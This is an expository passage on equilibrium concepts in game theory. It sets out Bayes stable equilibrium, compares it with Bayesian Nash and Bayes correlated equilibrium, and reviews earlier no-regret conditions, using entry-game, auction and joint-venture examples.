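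Koh proves in Theorem 1 that a decision rule is a BSE under the information structure $S$ if and only if some REE, under some expansion of $S$, produces it. The same equivalence therefore holds for outcome frequencies, which are usually all that an economist can observe. The proof closely follows that of the parallel theorem for BNE and Bayes correlated equilibrium in the 2016 article.

We can show that every BSE comes from an REE by replacing the mediator with a public source of information. In the informed-leader game, this could be a trade magazine that both firms read and that recommends every good market and one in three bad markets. Both firms are in after a recommendation and out otherwise. In general, let the extra signal be public and name an outcome $a$, drawn with probability $\sigma(a\mid\omega,t)$, and let the outcome function select that outcome. A player who sees the outcome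 then knows only their own signal $t_i$ and $a$, just as they did after the mediator's announcement. The condition for an REE is therefore the obedience condition, which holds because $\sigma$ is a BSE.

For the converse, start from any REE $\delta$ under an expansion of $S$. An observer who sees only the state and the original signals finds that the outcome $a$ occurs with probability

$$\sigma(a\mid\omega,t)=\sum_{\tilde t}\lambda(\tilde t\mid\omega,t)\,\delta(a\mid t,\tilde t),$$

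which is a decision rule. In the REE, a player does not want to deviate from $a$ after any extra signal $\tilde t_i$ that they might have received. There is one inequality for each such signal, and adding them all up gives the obedience condition for $\sigma$. For example, suppose that a firm stays in a market alongside its rival both when its own research puts the chance of a good market at 0.8 and when it puts the chance at 1. Without the research, its belief would be somewhere between the two. That is still above 3/4, so it would still stay.

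So the limit $m_2\le 2m_0$ holds in every REE with the informed-leader game's payoffs, whatever the firms have learned from research, consultants or each other. If an economist who trusted those payoffs found both firms in half of the markets and neither in a tenth, she could conclude that the markets were not in an REE without knowing anything about the firms' information.

### Assuming more and predicting less

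If a player would keep their action after every possible extra signal, then, averaging over the signals, they would also keep it without one. The converse does not hold, because a player who is content on average may want to switch after learning more. For example, under the rule that puts both firms in the market two-thirds of the time, a firm that learned the true state would leave the bad markets.

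For this reason, the set of BSE shrinks as the analyst assumes that the players know more. Koh derives this from Theorem 1. If $S$ is an expansion of $S'$, then every expansion of $S$ is also an expansion of $S'$, so any REE that is possible when the players know at least $S$ is also possible when they know at least $S'$. In the informed-leader game, if the analyst assumes that firm 1 knows whether the market is good, both firms must be in good markets and out of bad ones, whatever else they know. The range, which was 0 to 2/3, becomes the single value 1/2.

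This holds only when the analyst assumes a minimum for what the firms know. If the analyst instead claims to know exactly what they know, assuming less information does not necessarily widen the range of predictions. As shown at the start of this section, both firms are in half the time if only firm 1 is informed and never if neither is, so neither prediction contains the other.

The one-firm example shows how quickly the set can shrink. Suppose that the firm has its own signal, which is right with probability $q$, and may have more information besides. Bergemann and Morris work out how often it could invest in each state. For a payoff of 0.55 in good markets, the limits are:

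| Accuracy of the firm's own signal | Least investment in good markets | Most investment in bad markets |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 0% | 55.0% |
| 60% | 0% | 55.0% |
| 70% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| 80% | 43.6% | 31.0% |
| 90% | 71.8% | 15.5% |

A signal that is right 60% of the time does not narrow the analyst's predictions. The firm would not act on that signal alone, and the other information it might have could have all the same effects. The predictions start to narrow at an accuracy of about 65%, where a favourable signal is enough to make the firm invest.

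Assuming too little about the players' information thus leaves the analyst with a wide range of predictions, while assuming too much may lead to a wrong one. Theorem 1 covers only the case where the players have information that the analyst has left out. If firm 1 knows less than the analyst supposes, the true frequency of markets with both firms may be 0 while she predicts 1/2. The theorem also requires the players to understand their situation correctly, including the probabilities of the shocks and how outcomes depend on what everybody knows. It does not apply if a firm misjudges the reliability of its rival's research, however little the analyst assumes about signals.

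### Possible outcomes and likely ones

Some BSE outcomes depend on rather contrived information. The trade magazine has to recommend exactly a third of the bad markets. If it recommended more, $p$ would fall below 3/4 after a recommendation, and the two firms would no longer both stay. It is hard to see why a real magazine would make mistakes at just the highest rate that keeps both firms in the market, so the limits are best read as the extremes of what could happen.

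Information that makes an outcome possible also does not always bring it about. Whitmeyer (2026), in *What it is to Obey*, studies this problem in games where a designer sends players private signals and they then move once, at the same time. In one of these games, each of two players has a target action and one of two roles. A player in the first role does best by choosing their target whatever the other player does, while a player in the second role does best by choosing it only if the other player chooses theirs. If the designer tells the players their targets but not their roles, it is an equilibrium for both to choose their targets, but also for both to avoid them. If they learn their roles too, only the first equilibrium remains.

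Whitmeyer proves that a designer can safely, in all games of incomplete information, restrict herself to recommendations that players are willing to follow only if she assumes that they will choose the equilibrium she likes best. A recommendation reproduces one equilibrium without ruling out others.

Theorem 1 leaves the same question open for stable outcomes. After the magazine recommends a market, $p$ is exactly 3/4, and it would also be stable for only one firm to be in. In this example, a small change in the information rules that out. If the magazine recommended only 30% of the bad markets, $p$ would be about 0.77 after a recommendation, and each firm would want to be in the market regardless of what its rival did. Both firms would then be in 65% of the time, and no other REE would exist with that information. In some other games, no amount of information settles which outcome occurs.

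### Games with no stable outcome and games with many

A BSE does not always exist. In matching pennies, whichever outcome the mediator announces, the loser wants to turn their coin over. More information does not help, because payoffs do not depend on anything unknown. Randomising does not help either, because the players see the outcome drawn and the loser still wants to switch.

Entry games can have the same problem if one firm wants to be in the market only without its rival and the other only with its rival. Suppose firm 1 earns 0.5 alone and loses 0.5 if firm 2 is there, while firm 2 loses 0.5 alone and earns 0.5 if firm 1 is there. If the market is empty, firm 1 enters. Firm 2 then enters, firm 1 leaves, and firm 2 leaves too.

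Information can make this problem worse, because the set of BSE shrinks as players know more. Suppose the market is like this half the time, and the other half each firm loses 1.5 by being there alone, with the rival's presence having the same effect as before. If neither firm knows which kind of market it is, firm 1 expects to lose 0.5 by entering alone and firm 2 expects to lose 1, so an empty market is stable. If both firms know, the first kind of market has no stable outcome, so the game has no BSE.

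Koh has no general conditions for existence that cover the games economists usually estimate, and suggests checking case by case. But a BSE exists under any information structure if the game has a pure Nash equilibrium in every state, as does any entry game between two firms that both lose from each other's presence. To see this, suppose that all the players learn the state in addition to their original signals, and let the outcome function select a pure Nash outcome in each state. Nobody wants to deviate, so this is an REE under an expansion of the original information structure, and by Theorem 1 it gives a BSE under the original one.

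The battle of the sexes is at the other extreme. Two people would rather go out together than apart, but one prefers the ballet and the other a football match. Only the two outcomes in which they go out together are stable. Any decision rule that sends them to the ballet with probability $w$ and to the football with probability $1-w$ is a BSE, so there is a continuum of equilibria and the theory does not determine $w$.

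More generally, the set of BSE is *convex*, meaning that any weighted average of two BSE is also a BSE. The obedience condition is linear, so its left side for $\lambda\sigma^1+(1-\lambda)\sigma^2$, where $\lambda$ is now a weight between 0 and 1, is the same weighted average of its left sides for $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$. If both of those are at least zero, so is the average. The players do not need to know which of the two rules the mediator is using. In the informed-leader game with nobody informed, let the mediator follow one of two rules with equal probability: "both in exactly when the market is good" or "both out always". After hearing "both out", the firms believe the market is good with probability 1/3, because that announcement comes in all the bad markets and half of the good ones. This probability is still low enough that they stay out.

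The set of BNE outcomes is not convex. In the battle of the sexes, both people going to the ballet is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the football. An equal mixture of the two would have them always go together, half the time to each event, which they cannot achieve by randomising independently. The set of BSE is convex, so if some markets follow one BSE and others follow another, the pooled frequencies are those of a single BSE. An economist therefore does not have to sort the markets by equilibrium first.

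Linearity also makes it easy to test whether a BSE exists. The unknowns are the probabilities $\sigma(a\mid\omega,t)$, which cannot be negative, must add up to 1 for each state and list of signals, and must satisfy the obedience inequalities. Finding such probabilities, or showing that there are none, is a *linear program*, which computers can solve quickly even when it is large. With nobody informed, the informed-leader game has eight unknowns, one for each of the four outcomes in each of the two states, and eight obedience inequalities, one for each firm and outcome. If $g$ and $b$ are the probabilities of "both in" in good and bad markets, the inequality for that outcome is $g\ge 3b$. Maximising the overall probability of "both in", $\tfrac12(g+b)$, gives $g=1$ and $b=\tfrac13$, and so the 2/3 found earlier. If each of two firms knows its own shock and each shock can take ten values, there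 are 400 unknowns and 80 obedience inequalities, which is still a small problem.

When all the players know the state, one can instead list the pure Nash outcomes of each state separately, as economists usually do. This doesn't work when players are unsure of the state, because what they infer from an outcome also depends on how often it occurs in other states. The linear program handles all the states at once. It can also require the decision rule to reproduce the frequencies in a data set, which makes it possible to estimate payoffs.

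## How Bayes stable equilibrium compares with Bayesian Nash, pure Nash and Bayes correlated equilibrium

The two-type entry game, where each firm knows its own shock, has only one Bayesian Nash equilibrium (BNE), and in it both firms are in the market with probability 1/4. In a Bayes stable equilibrium (BSE), the firms are never both in the market, because either would then rather leave. The two concepts therefore have no prediction in common.

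In the informed-leader game, BNE puts too few firms in the market instead of too many. Both firms are never in the market under BNE, but under every BSE both are in half of the time if firm 1 knows at least whether the market is good. An economist therefore can't use a simple rule to turn BNE predictions into stable ones, such as expecting fewer firms once a market has settled. Koh concludes that the two sets of predictions are in general unrelated.

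### When a Bayesian Nash equilibrium is stable

Some BNE are still stable. If no player ever wants to change their action after seeing the outcome, then each player's action is also optimal on average, so the strategies form a BNE. BNE and rational expectations equilibrium (REE) therefore overlap in the outcome functions that separate strategies can produce and that leave no player with regret.

The simplest case is a game with dominant actions. Suppose the good shock in the two-type game is 1.2 instead of 0.6. A firm with the good shock then wants to be in the market whether or not its rival is, and a firm with the shock −0.5 wants to be out either way, so nothing that either firm sees can change its choice.

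But the action has to be best in every state that the player thinks possible, as well as against every action of the rival. Suppose that two firms do not compete, so that $k=0$, and that each earns 1 by entering a good market and loses 2 by entering a bad one. The two kinds of market are equally likely, and only firm 1 knows which kind this is. Before it sees firm 1's action, firm 2 expects to lose 0.5 by entering, so it stays out. When it sees firm 1 enter, it learns that the market is good and wants to enter too, even though firm 1's presence has no effect on its profit.

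A BNE is also stable if the players can predict each other's actions with certainty, because they then learn nothing from seeing them and their own actions remain optimal. Players can do this whenever they all have the same information and nobody randomises, or when nobody's action ever varies, as in the BNE of the one-informed structure in which firm 2 always enters and firm 1 always stays out. An *ex post equilibrium*, in which no player would change their action even after learning everybody's signals, is stable too.

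Sometimes only part of the group can predict everybody's actions. Taneva and Mathevet (2022), in *Organized Information Transmission*, studied this case with organisations in mind. In their *single-meeting scheme*, there is at most one meeting, and who attends can depend on the news. Everyone at the meeting hears the same thing, and the others learn only that they were not invited. The people at the meeting know who is missing and what the missing people believe, so if nobody randomises, they can work out what everyone will do and never regret their own actions. The people who were absent may regret theirs.

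For example, in the battle of the sexes, two people each have a favourite event. If they go to the same event, the person who prefers it gets 3 and the other gets 2. If they go to different events, both get 0. A mutual friend phones one of them, each with probability 2/7, or neither, with probability 3/7. The friend sends the person called to the other's favourite event, and anyone who gets no call goes to their own favourite.

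A person who gets a call knows that the other did not, and so knows where the other will be. A person who gets no call puts the chance that the other is coming to their favourite event at 2/5. They expect a payoff of 1.2 from either event, so they are willing to go to their favourite. These plans form a BNE, but three times in seven the two people end up at different events and each wishes they had gone to the other one. In a BSE, they always go to the same event.

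Taneva and Mathevet also characterise the outcomes that such schemes can produce in any finite game. Each player may have one action that only has to be best on average, which is the one they take when not invited. Every other action must be a best reply to each combination of the others' actions that it occurs with. If everybody always attends the meeting, only this second requirement remains, and it is the obedience condition of BSE for players with no signals of their own. So when an economist assumes nothing about what the players know, the BSE outcomes are those that BNE can produce without randomising when all information is public.

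### Pure Nash equilibrium as a special case

Pure Nash equilibrium has a much closer relationship to stability. Koh's Theorem 2 shows that, with complete information, an outcome function is an REE if and only if every outcome it selects in a state is a pure Nash equilibrium of that state. Each player's signal is then the state itself, so the REE condition contains no sum:

$$\psi(\omega)\,\delta(a\mid\omega)\,\big[u_i(a,\omega)-u_i(a_i',a_{-i},\omega)\big]\;\ge\;0.$$

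If the outcome $a$ occurs in state $\omega$, both probabilities are positive, and dividing by them leaves the definition of a pure Nash equilibrium. Conversely, if $a$ is a pure Nash outcome, the bracket is at least zero, so the inequality holds. BSE gives the same answer as REE here because the players' signals already contain the whole state, so a decision rule and an outcome function can depend on the same information.

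The outcome function thus selects among pure Nash outcomes. In the two-type game, it cannot select the equilibrium in which both firms randomise. With complete information, a stable outcome function exists only if every state has at least one pure Nash outcome.

The second part of the theorem concerns private values, where each player's payoff depends on the actions and on that player's own component of the state, $\omega_i$. It shows that the stable outcomes are the same whether each player knows only their own component or all the players know everything. (The printed statement names the private structure on both sides, but Koh's proof has the complete structure on one of them.)

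The proof takes a few lines. When each player knows only their own component, the REE condition is

$$\sum_{\omega_{-i}}\psi(\omega)\,\delta(a\mid\omega)\,\big[u_i(a,\omega_i)-u_i(a_i',a_{-i},\omega_i)\big]\;\ge\;0.$$

The bracket does not contain $\omega_{-i}$, so it factors out of the sum. The remaining sum is the probability that player $i$ has the component $\omega_i$ and the outcome is $a$. If $a$ occurs in some state, this probability is positive for every player's component in that state. Every player's bracket must then be at least zero, so $a$ is a pure Nash outcome of that state. Conversely, summing the complete-information inequalities over all values of $\omega_{-i}$ gives the inequality above.

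In the two-type game, a firm that learns something about its rival's shock from the outcome has no use for that information. A player in a Nash equilibrium with complete information uses the rival's type to predict the rival's action, but here the firm already sees the action.

The same step fails for BNE because the player has to average over the rival's possible actions, which depend on the rival's shock, so the bracket stays inside the sum. Private and complete information therefore give different BNE predictions. With private information, both firms are in the market with probability 1/4. With complete information, that probability is 0 if the firms settle on one entrant when both shocks are good, and 0.09 if they randomise.

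### Players who are unsure of their own payoffs

An economist who is confident that payoffs are private values and that each firm knows its own shock doesn't have to decide what the firms know about each other. Extra information could only narrow the set of BSE, and every pure Nash outcome stays in the set however much the firms know, so her stable predictions are the same in all cases. Studies of entry have long differed on whether to assume complete or private information, but under these conditions the choice doesn't affect predictions for settled markets.

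Incomplete information changes the stable predictions only when players are unsure of their own payoffs. The two-type game shows this if we weaken the assumption that each firm knows its own shock. Both firms are still never in together, because no belief about the shock can make sharing the market worthwhile. But the chance of an empty market becomes uncertain:

| What the firms know at least | Chance of an empty market in a BSE |
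|---|---|
| Both shocks | 1/4 |
| Each its own shock | 1/4 |
| Firm 1 its own shock, firm 2 nothing | 0 to 11/24 |
| Nothing | 0 to 11/12 |

The lower limit is 0 because firm 2 expects to earn 0.05 from being in alone, so it could always be in while firm 1 stays out. The upper limits depend on when an uninformed firm stays out of an empty market, which it does if it puts the chance that its own shock is good at 5/11 or less. If neither firm knows anything, the mediator can announce "both out" whenever at least one shock is bad and in two-thirds of the cases where both are good. Each firm then puts the chance that its own shock is good at exactly 5/11. If firm 1 knows its own shock, it never stays out of an empty market when that shock is good, which halves the upper limit.

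In the informed-leader game, one shock determines both firms' profits, so firm 2 also cares about what it can learn from firm 1's action. In practice, the case for using BSE instead of the simpler pure Nash equilibrium depends on whether firms are unsure of their own prospects.

### Recommendations in private

Bayes correlated equilibrium (BCE) uses the same imaginary mediator and the same kind of decision rule as BSE. The only difference is that the mediator tells each player in private which action to take and does not announce the others' actions. The decision rule is a BCE if, for every player $i$, signal $t_i$, recommended action $a_i$ and alternative $a_i'$,

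$$\sum_{\omega,\,t_{-i},\,a_{-i}}\psi(\omega)\,\pi(t\mid\omega)\,\sigma(a\mid\omega,t)\,\big[u_i(a,\omega)-u_i(a_i',a_{-i},\omega)\big]\;\ge\;0.$$

This condition differs from BSE's obedience condition only in that it also sums over the others' actions $a_{-i}$, which the player does not see. If the players know the state, BCE reduces to *correlated equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. The phone calls in the battle of the sexes produce a correlated equilibrium. With only one player, there are no other actions to see, so BCE and BSE are identical.

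Bergemann and Morris note in their 2013 article that BCE is weaker than all the versions of correlated equilibrium previously proposed for games with private information, because the mediator may know facts that no player knows. They concede that this looks contrived as a starting point for a definition, but justify it by the result it leads to. In their 2016 article on comparing information structures, they proved for general finite games that a decision rule is a BCE under an information structure $S$ if and only if some BNE, under some expansion of $S$, produces it. BSE is related to REE in the same way.

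Oyama (2023), in *Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, gives a short proof for players with no signals of their own. It has the same two steps as the proof for BSE, except that the signal replacing the mediator is private, so each player receives only their own recommendation.

In the two-type game, when each firm knows at least its own shock, BCE allows both firms to be in the market with any probability from 0 to 1/4. Suppose that when both shocks are good, the mediator recommends entry to both firms with probability $z$ and otherwise to one firm chosen by a coin toss. When only one shock is good, the mediator recommends entry to that firm alone. A firm with a good shock that is told to stay out knows that its rival is in, so it obeys. A firm told to enter puts the chance of meeting its rival at 1/2 or less, so it expects to profit and also obeys. Both firms therefore obey for any $z$, and both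 are in the market with probability $z/4$. The probability can't exceed 1/4, because a firm with a bad shock never enters.

BCE also allows too many empty markets. Suppose an industry insider sometimes warns a firm that its rival is about to enter. When both shocks are good, the insider warns one firm, chosen by a coin toss. When only one is good, the insider gives that firm a false warning a third of the time. A firm with a good shock and a warning believes it would meet its rival with probability 0.6 and expects to break even by entering, so it is willing to stay out. The market is then empty with probability 5/12, compared with 1/4 in a BSE. In one market out of six, a false warning keeps out a firm that could earn 0.6 and would enter if it saw that the market was empty.

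### Why every stable equilibrium is a correlated one

Every BSE is a BCE (Koh, Theorem 3). For a given recommended action, the left side of the BCE condition is the sum of the left sides of the BSE conditions, one for each combination of the others' actions. BSE requires each of these to be at least zero, so their sum is too. A player who would not deviate after seeing the others' actions, whatever they are, would also not deviate without seeing them.

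The converse fails because a positive term can offset a negative one. For firm 1 with the shock 0.6 in the BNE of the two-type game, the possibility that firm 2 is also in contributes 1/4 × (−0.4) = −0.1, and the possibility that firm 2 is out contributes 1/4 × 0.6 = 0.15. The sum is 0.05, so the BNE is a BCE, but the first term is negative, so the BNE is not a BSE.

The theorem implies that an economist who uses BCE on settled markets makes no error, as long as she is right about the payoffs and the players' minimum information, because every stable outcome can arise in some BNE under some richer information. For example, the pattern in which only one firm is in the market when both shocks are good is a BNE if both firms know both shocks. Her predictions will be less precise than they could be, but if she uses BSE on a market that has not settled, she may rule out what actually happened.

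Koh states in Corollary 3 that assuming players know more can only narrow the set of BCE, as with BSE. BNE and REE follow no such rule. The same information can narrow the BCE and BSE sets by different amounts. If both firms in the two-type game know both shocks instead of only their own, the highest probability of both being in under BCE falls from 1/4 to 3/28 (about 0.11), while the extra knowledge has no effect in a BSE.

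### Where private recommendations make a difference

The gap between BCE and BSE depends on whether players gain or lose from each other's presence. In *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris add a second firm to the investment example, where investing loses 1 in a bad market and earns 0.55 in a good one. Each firm's payoff from investing changes by $\varepsilon$ if the other also invests. Neither firm has private information, and the mediator wants to maximize investment.

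Oyama solves this problem for both signs of $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon=0.15$, so that the firms benefit from each other's investment, both firms invest in every good market and in about 82% of bad ones under the best BCE. They always act together, so each can infer the other's action from its own recommendation. A public announcement does equally well, and the outcome is also a BSE.

If $\varepsilon=-0.15$, the best BCE has both firms investing in every good market. In bad markets, exactly one firm invests 80% of the time and neither invests the other 20%, so each firm invests 70% of the time overall. A firm told to invest does not know whether the other will invest too, and it expects to break even. If it could see that it was the only investor, it would know that the market was bad, and it would leave. In a BSE, the mediator must therefore have either both firms or neither invest in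 a bad market. It can have both invest in only about 35% of bad markets, so each firm invests at most 67% of the time.

Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, report the same pattern for a designer who acts in the players' joint interest. Public signals are best when players gain from doing the same thing, like depositors deciding whether to leave their money in a bank, and private signals are best when players gain from doing different things, like competing shops. So whether they can see each other matters more for competing shops than for firms that benefit from each other.

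Economists have also narrowed BCE in another way, with much less effect. Denti and Ravid (2023), in *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention*, assume that information is costly and that more informative signals always cost more. A player would then not acquire information to tell two situations apart if one action were best in both. Denti and Ravid show that this adds one condition to BCE, which they call *separation*. It requires that recommendations leading to different beliefs not share a best action.

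In Denti and Ravid's example, two investors each get 2 if both fund the better of two projects, 1 if both fund the worse one, and 0 otherwise, including when either keeps the money in the market. It is stable for them to sometimes both fund the same project and sometimes both stay in the market, since neither gains by changing action alone. This arrangement violates separation because funding the project is also a best action when the other investor stays in the market, so neither would gain from knowing which case applied. Lowering the market's return by any amount, however small, rules out the arrangement, because nobody would then stay in the market. Denti and Ravid prove that for almost all payoffs, outcomes that satisfy separation come arbitrarily close to every Bayes correlated equilibrium.

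Stability narrows the predictions much more robustly than BCE does. In the two-type game, it rules out both firms being in for any good shock between 0 and 1, while BCE allows this with positive probability for each such shock. The difference can also be large in real data. When Koh estimated the payoffs of McDonald's and Burger King under both concepts, the set of parameter values compatible with the data was at most about 5% as large under BSE as under BCE, measured by multiplying the ranges of all twelve parameters. Multiplying the ranges magnifies the difference, since shortening each one by a little over a fifth would be enough to produce it.

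The table compares the concepts, with the last column assuming that each firm in the two-type game knows at least its own shock.

| Concept | What a player knows when deciding whether to change action | Regret after play | Covers all richer information for | Chance that both firms are in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Nash | own signal | possible | no other concept | 1/4 |
| Pure Nash, complete information | the state and everyone's actions | impossible | no other concept | 0 |
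| Rational expectations | own signal and everyone's actions | impossible | no other concept | 0 |
| Bayes stable | own signal, everyone's actions and possibly more | impossible | rational expectations | 0 |
| Bayes correlated | own signal, own recommended action and possibly more | possible | Bayesian Nash | 0 to 1/4 |

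## Earlier conditions that rule out regret after play

Koh's outcome functions describe the players' joint behavior. Economists had looked for play without regret long before, and most used a separate strategy for each player, as in ordinary game theory. Their conditions differ mainly in how much the players see after play.

This can matter a lot, for example in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three companies bid for an oil field. Their estimates are independent, and each is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The field's value to a company is that company's estimate plus half of each rival's. In the symmetric Bayesian Nash equilibrium (BNE), each company bids 1.75 times its estimate.

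If the estimates are 0.8, 0.76 and 0, the first company wins and pays 1.33. It can work out the runner-up's estimate from the price, and it expects the third estimate to be half the runner-up's, so it values the field at 1.37 and would not change its bid. But if the auctioneer publishes all the bids, the company learns that the third estimate was 0 and that it paid 1.33 for a field worth 1.18. Green and Laffont (1987), in *Posterior Implementability in a Two-Person Decision Problem*, credit Paul Milgrom with the general point that bidders in such an auction would not regret their bids after learning the second-highest bid, but that some usually would after seeing all the bids.

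### Messages that nobody wants to take back

Green and Laffont had contracts in mind. For example, two firms considering a joint venture talk without committing themselves and then decide whether to sign. By the time they sign, each has drawn conclusions from what the other said.

Each firm $i$ has a private finding $x_i$. The venture is worth $v_i(x_1,x_2)$ to firm $i$, which rises with both findings, and not going ahead is worth 0. A *mechanism* gives each firm a set of possible messages and specifies the probability $g(m_1,m_2)$ that the venture goes ahead after the messages $m_1$ and $m_2$. In a BNE, firm 1's message has to be best on average over the messages that firm 2 might send. Green and Laffont require it to be best after firm 1 has seen firm 2's message too:

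$$g(m_1,m_2)\,\mathrm{E}[v_1\mid x_1,m_2]\;\ge\;g(m_1',m_2)\,\mathrm{E}[v_1\mid x_1,m_2]$$

for every alternative message $m_1'$, and likewise for firm 2. They call strategies with this property *posterior optimal*, and a rule for deciding on the venture *posterior implementable* if some mechanism produces it with such strategies.

The expected value of the venture is the same on both sides of the inequality, because firm 1 has already seen $m_2$. If that value is positive, firm 1 wants the highest probability it can get, and if it is negative, the lowest. Firm 1 is content with a probability in between only if it expects exactly zero. Green and Laffont prove that the probability of the venture therefore takes at most two values, except for findings that have zero probability. On a graph with one firm's finding on each axis, the boundary between the regions where the probability takes each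 value is a descending staircase. At each step, a firm whose finding lies on the boundary expects exactly zero from the venture, given the range of the other firm's findings that the step covers.

The simplest staircase has one corner. Suppose that each firm's finding is equally likely to be any number between −1 and 1, independently of the other's, and that the venture is worth a firm's own finding plus half of its partner's. The venture goes ahead if both firms vote yes, and each votes yes if its finding is above −0.2. A firm with a finding of exactly −0.2 that sees its partner vote yes expects the partner's finding to be 0.4 and the venture to be worth zero. A firm with a better finding expects a gain, so it does not regret voting yes. If the partner votes no, a firm's own vote makes no difference.

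Suppose instead that the firms report their findings and the probability that the venture goes ahead rises gradually with the sum of the reports. A firm with a finding of −0.1 that sees its partner report 0.4 believes the venture is worth 0.1 to it. It wants to raise its report to the highest one allowed, so this rule fails the test.

This result conflicts with the *revelation principle*, a standard tool of the field. Under that principle, any outcome achievable in a BNE of some mechanism is also achievable by asking the players to report what they know, with honesty as an equilibrium. Honest reports reveal everything, and after seeing them, some players would usually want to change theirs. Mechanisms with few messages reveal less, which makes regret easier to avoid, but the decision can then take less account of what the players know.

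Green and Laffont work through an example with four equally likely pairs of findings. Under BNE, the rule that is best for the two players together sometimes decides by lottery, but it requires them to reveal everything, and one of them would then want to change their message whenever the lottery applies. The posterior implementable rules are unanimity, letting one player decide, and mixtures of any one of these with always or never going ahead. A mixture of unanimity with letting player 1 decide is not posterior implementable, because player 2 would sometimes stop being honest after seeing player 1's message. The set of posterior implementable rules is therefore not convex, unlike the set of Bayes stable equilibria (BSE).

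The theorem covers two players choosing between two options, with public messages and no payments between them. Green and Laffont left other cases open. The condition applies to any game if actions replace messages, but it is demanding. In both the two-type entry game and the informed-leader game, the only BNE leaves some firm with regret, so neither game has posterior optimal strategies.

### When players learn each other's signals

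An *ex post equilibrium* is a list of strategies in which each player's action is best even if everybody's signals become public. If $\bar u_i(a,t)$ is player $i$'s expected payoff from the outcome $a$ given all the signals $t$, then

$$\bar u_i\big(s_i(t_i),s_{-i}(t_{-i}),t\big)\;\ge\;\bar u_i\big(a_i',s_{-i}(t_{-i}),t\big)$$

for every player, every list of signals and every alternative action. The inequality does not involve the probabilities of the signals, so the players can disagree about the odds, or be wrong about them, and still have no regrets.

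The oil auction has such an equilibrium if only two companies take part, with each bidding 1.5 times its estimate. If the estimates are 0.8 and 0.76, the winner pays 1.14 for a field worth 1.18 to it. To win, the loser would have had to pay 1.2 for a field worth 1.16 to it. With three companies, each bid has to allow for a third estimate that the bidder cannot infer from its own estimate or the price.

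Green and Laffont compare this case, which they call Nash implementability, with their own condition, posterior implementability. Under Nash implementability, each player knows everything the others know. If other players' information affects a player only through their actions, the two conditions coincide, which parallels Koh's result on private values. If it also affects the player's payoff directly, fewer rules are Nash implementable than posterior implementable.

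Few games have ex post equilibria, but many large games come close. Ehud Kalai (2004), in *Large Robust Games*, studied games with many players who move at the same time. He called an equilibrium *hindsight stable* if nobody wants to change action after learning all the actions and all the players' types, which is a stronger requirement than Koh makes, since Koh's players see only the actions. Kalai assumed that

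- the players' types are independent of each other;
- the lists of possible types and actions are finite and stay the same as the number of players grows;
- a player's payoff depends on the others only through the proportion of them with each combination of type and action, and changes little if those proportions change little.

He proved that, in every equilibrium and for any tolerance $\varepsilon$, the probability that some player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching falls exponentially with the number of players.

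A version of the two-type entry game with many firms shows why. Let a firm that enters earn its shock, 0.6 or −0.5, minus the share of its $m$ rivals that also enter. As before, a firm enters exactly when its shock is 0.6. It then expects half of its rivals to enter, and regrets entering if more than 60% of them do. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of rivals that enter exceeds its expected value by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2\varepsilon^2 m}$. The probability that the firm regrets entering is 50% with one rival, 17% with 10, 1.8% with 100, and about three in a million with 500.

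The tolerance is needed because small regrets may remain common. If the good shock is 0.3 instead of 0.6, then in one equilibrium firms with a good shock enter with probability 0.6. Each expects 30% of its rivals to enter and expects to earn nothing. The actual share is above 30% nearly half the time, however many rivals there are. With 100 rivals, though, a firm that regrets entering usually loses less than 0.1.

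It is essential that the players' signals are independent. Suppose 1,000 firms consider entering a market that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each entrant earns 1 if the market is good and loses 1 if it is bad, however many others enter. Each firm's research is right 60% of the time, with independent errors, and each firm enters if its own research is favourable. About 600 firms enter a good market and about 400 enter a bad one, so everyone can tell from the number of entrants which it is, and in either case about 400 firms wish they had done the opposite. Although the errors are independent, the signals are correlated because they are all about the same market, and adding firms makes the problem worse.

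Joyee Deb and Kalai (2015), in *Stability in Large Bayesian Games with Heterogeneous Players*, extended the result to players who do not treat their opponents as interchangeable, and allowed infinitely many types and actions. Instead of assuming anonymity, they limited how much any single opponent can affect a player's payoff. This could describe a market with many small shops of different kinds. Neither result covers a market in which two burger chains compete, since each chain has a large effect on the other.

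### Strategies that respond to what others do

Minelli and Polemarchakis call a game in which strategies can respond to the others' actions a *game with rational expectations*. They describe a player's information by which states the player can tell apart. A player may act differently in two states only if the player's own information distinguishes the states or some other player acts differently in them. A Nash equilibrium of such a game is a list of strategies in which no player can do better by switching to another strategy that satisfies this restriction.

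Their main result is that the players' information is then "essentially symmetric", meaning that the actions would still be an equilibrium if every player knew only what the list of actions reveals. Let $K_i$ be what player $i$ knows in equilibrium, which is their own information plus what the others' actions reveal, and let $K^*$ be what all the actions together reveal. The proof has four steps.

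1. Player $i$'s action depends only on $K_i$. Someone who knows $K_i$ can therefore work out player $i$'s action, as well as those of the others, so $K_i$ includes everything in $K^*$.
2. Player $i$'s strategy is the best of all the strategies that use $K_i$, because this is an equilibrium.
3. The strategy needs only $K^*$, because $K^*$ already includes player $i$'s own action.
4. The strategies that use only $K^*$ are some of those that use $K_i$. One that is best among the larger group and belongs to the smaller group is also best in the smaller group.

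In the two-type entry game, suppose firm 1 has priority when both shocks are good. If firm 1 is in the market alone, firm 2 knows whether its own shock is good, but firm 1 still does not. This difference in information does not affect what they do, because firm 2 would also stay out if it knew only that firm 1 was in.

The converse is false, because two pieces of information can matter together when neither would alone. Minelli and Polemarchakis give an example with three equally likely states. Player 1 knows whether the state is the first one, and player 2 knows the state exactly. Player 1 chooses between actions T and B, and their payoff does not depend on player 2's action:

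| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's payoff from T | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Player 1's payoff from B | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Player 2's best action | R | R | L |

Player 1 prefers T in state 1 and on average over states 2 and 3, so in the BNE player 1 always plays T. Player 1 would also always play T after learning only what player 2's action reveals, which is whether the state is 3. But when player 1 knows that the state is not 1 and then sees R, they can tell that it is state 2 and wish they had played B.

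Oddly, the definition can let players act on information that none of them has. Suppose that neither firm in the informed-leader game knows whether the market is good, yet both are in every good market and out of every bad one. The definition allows firm 1's action to vary with the state because firm 2's does, and vice versa, so these strategies satisfy it. Koh's outcome functions depend only on the players' signals, so they exclude this case. The same outcome is a BSE, but there it represents information that the analyst has left out.

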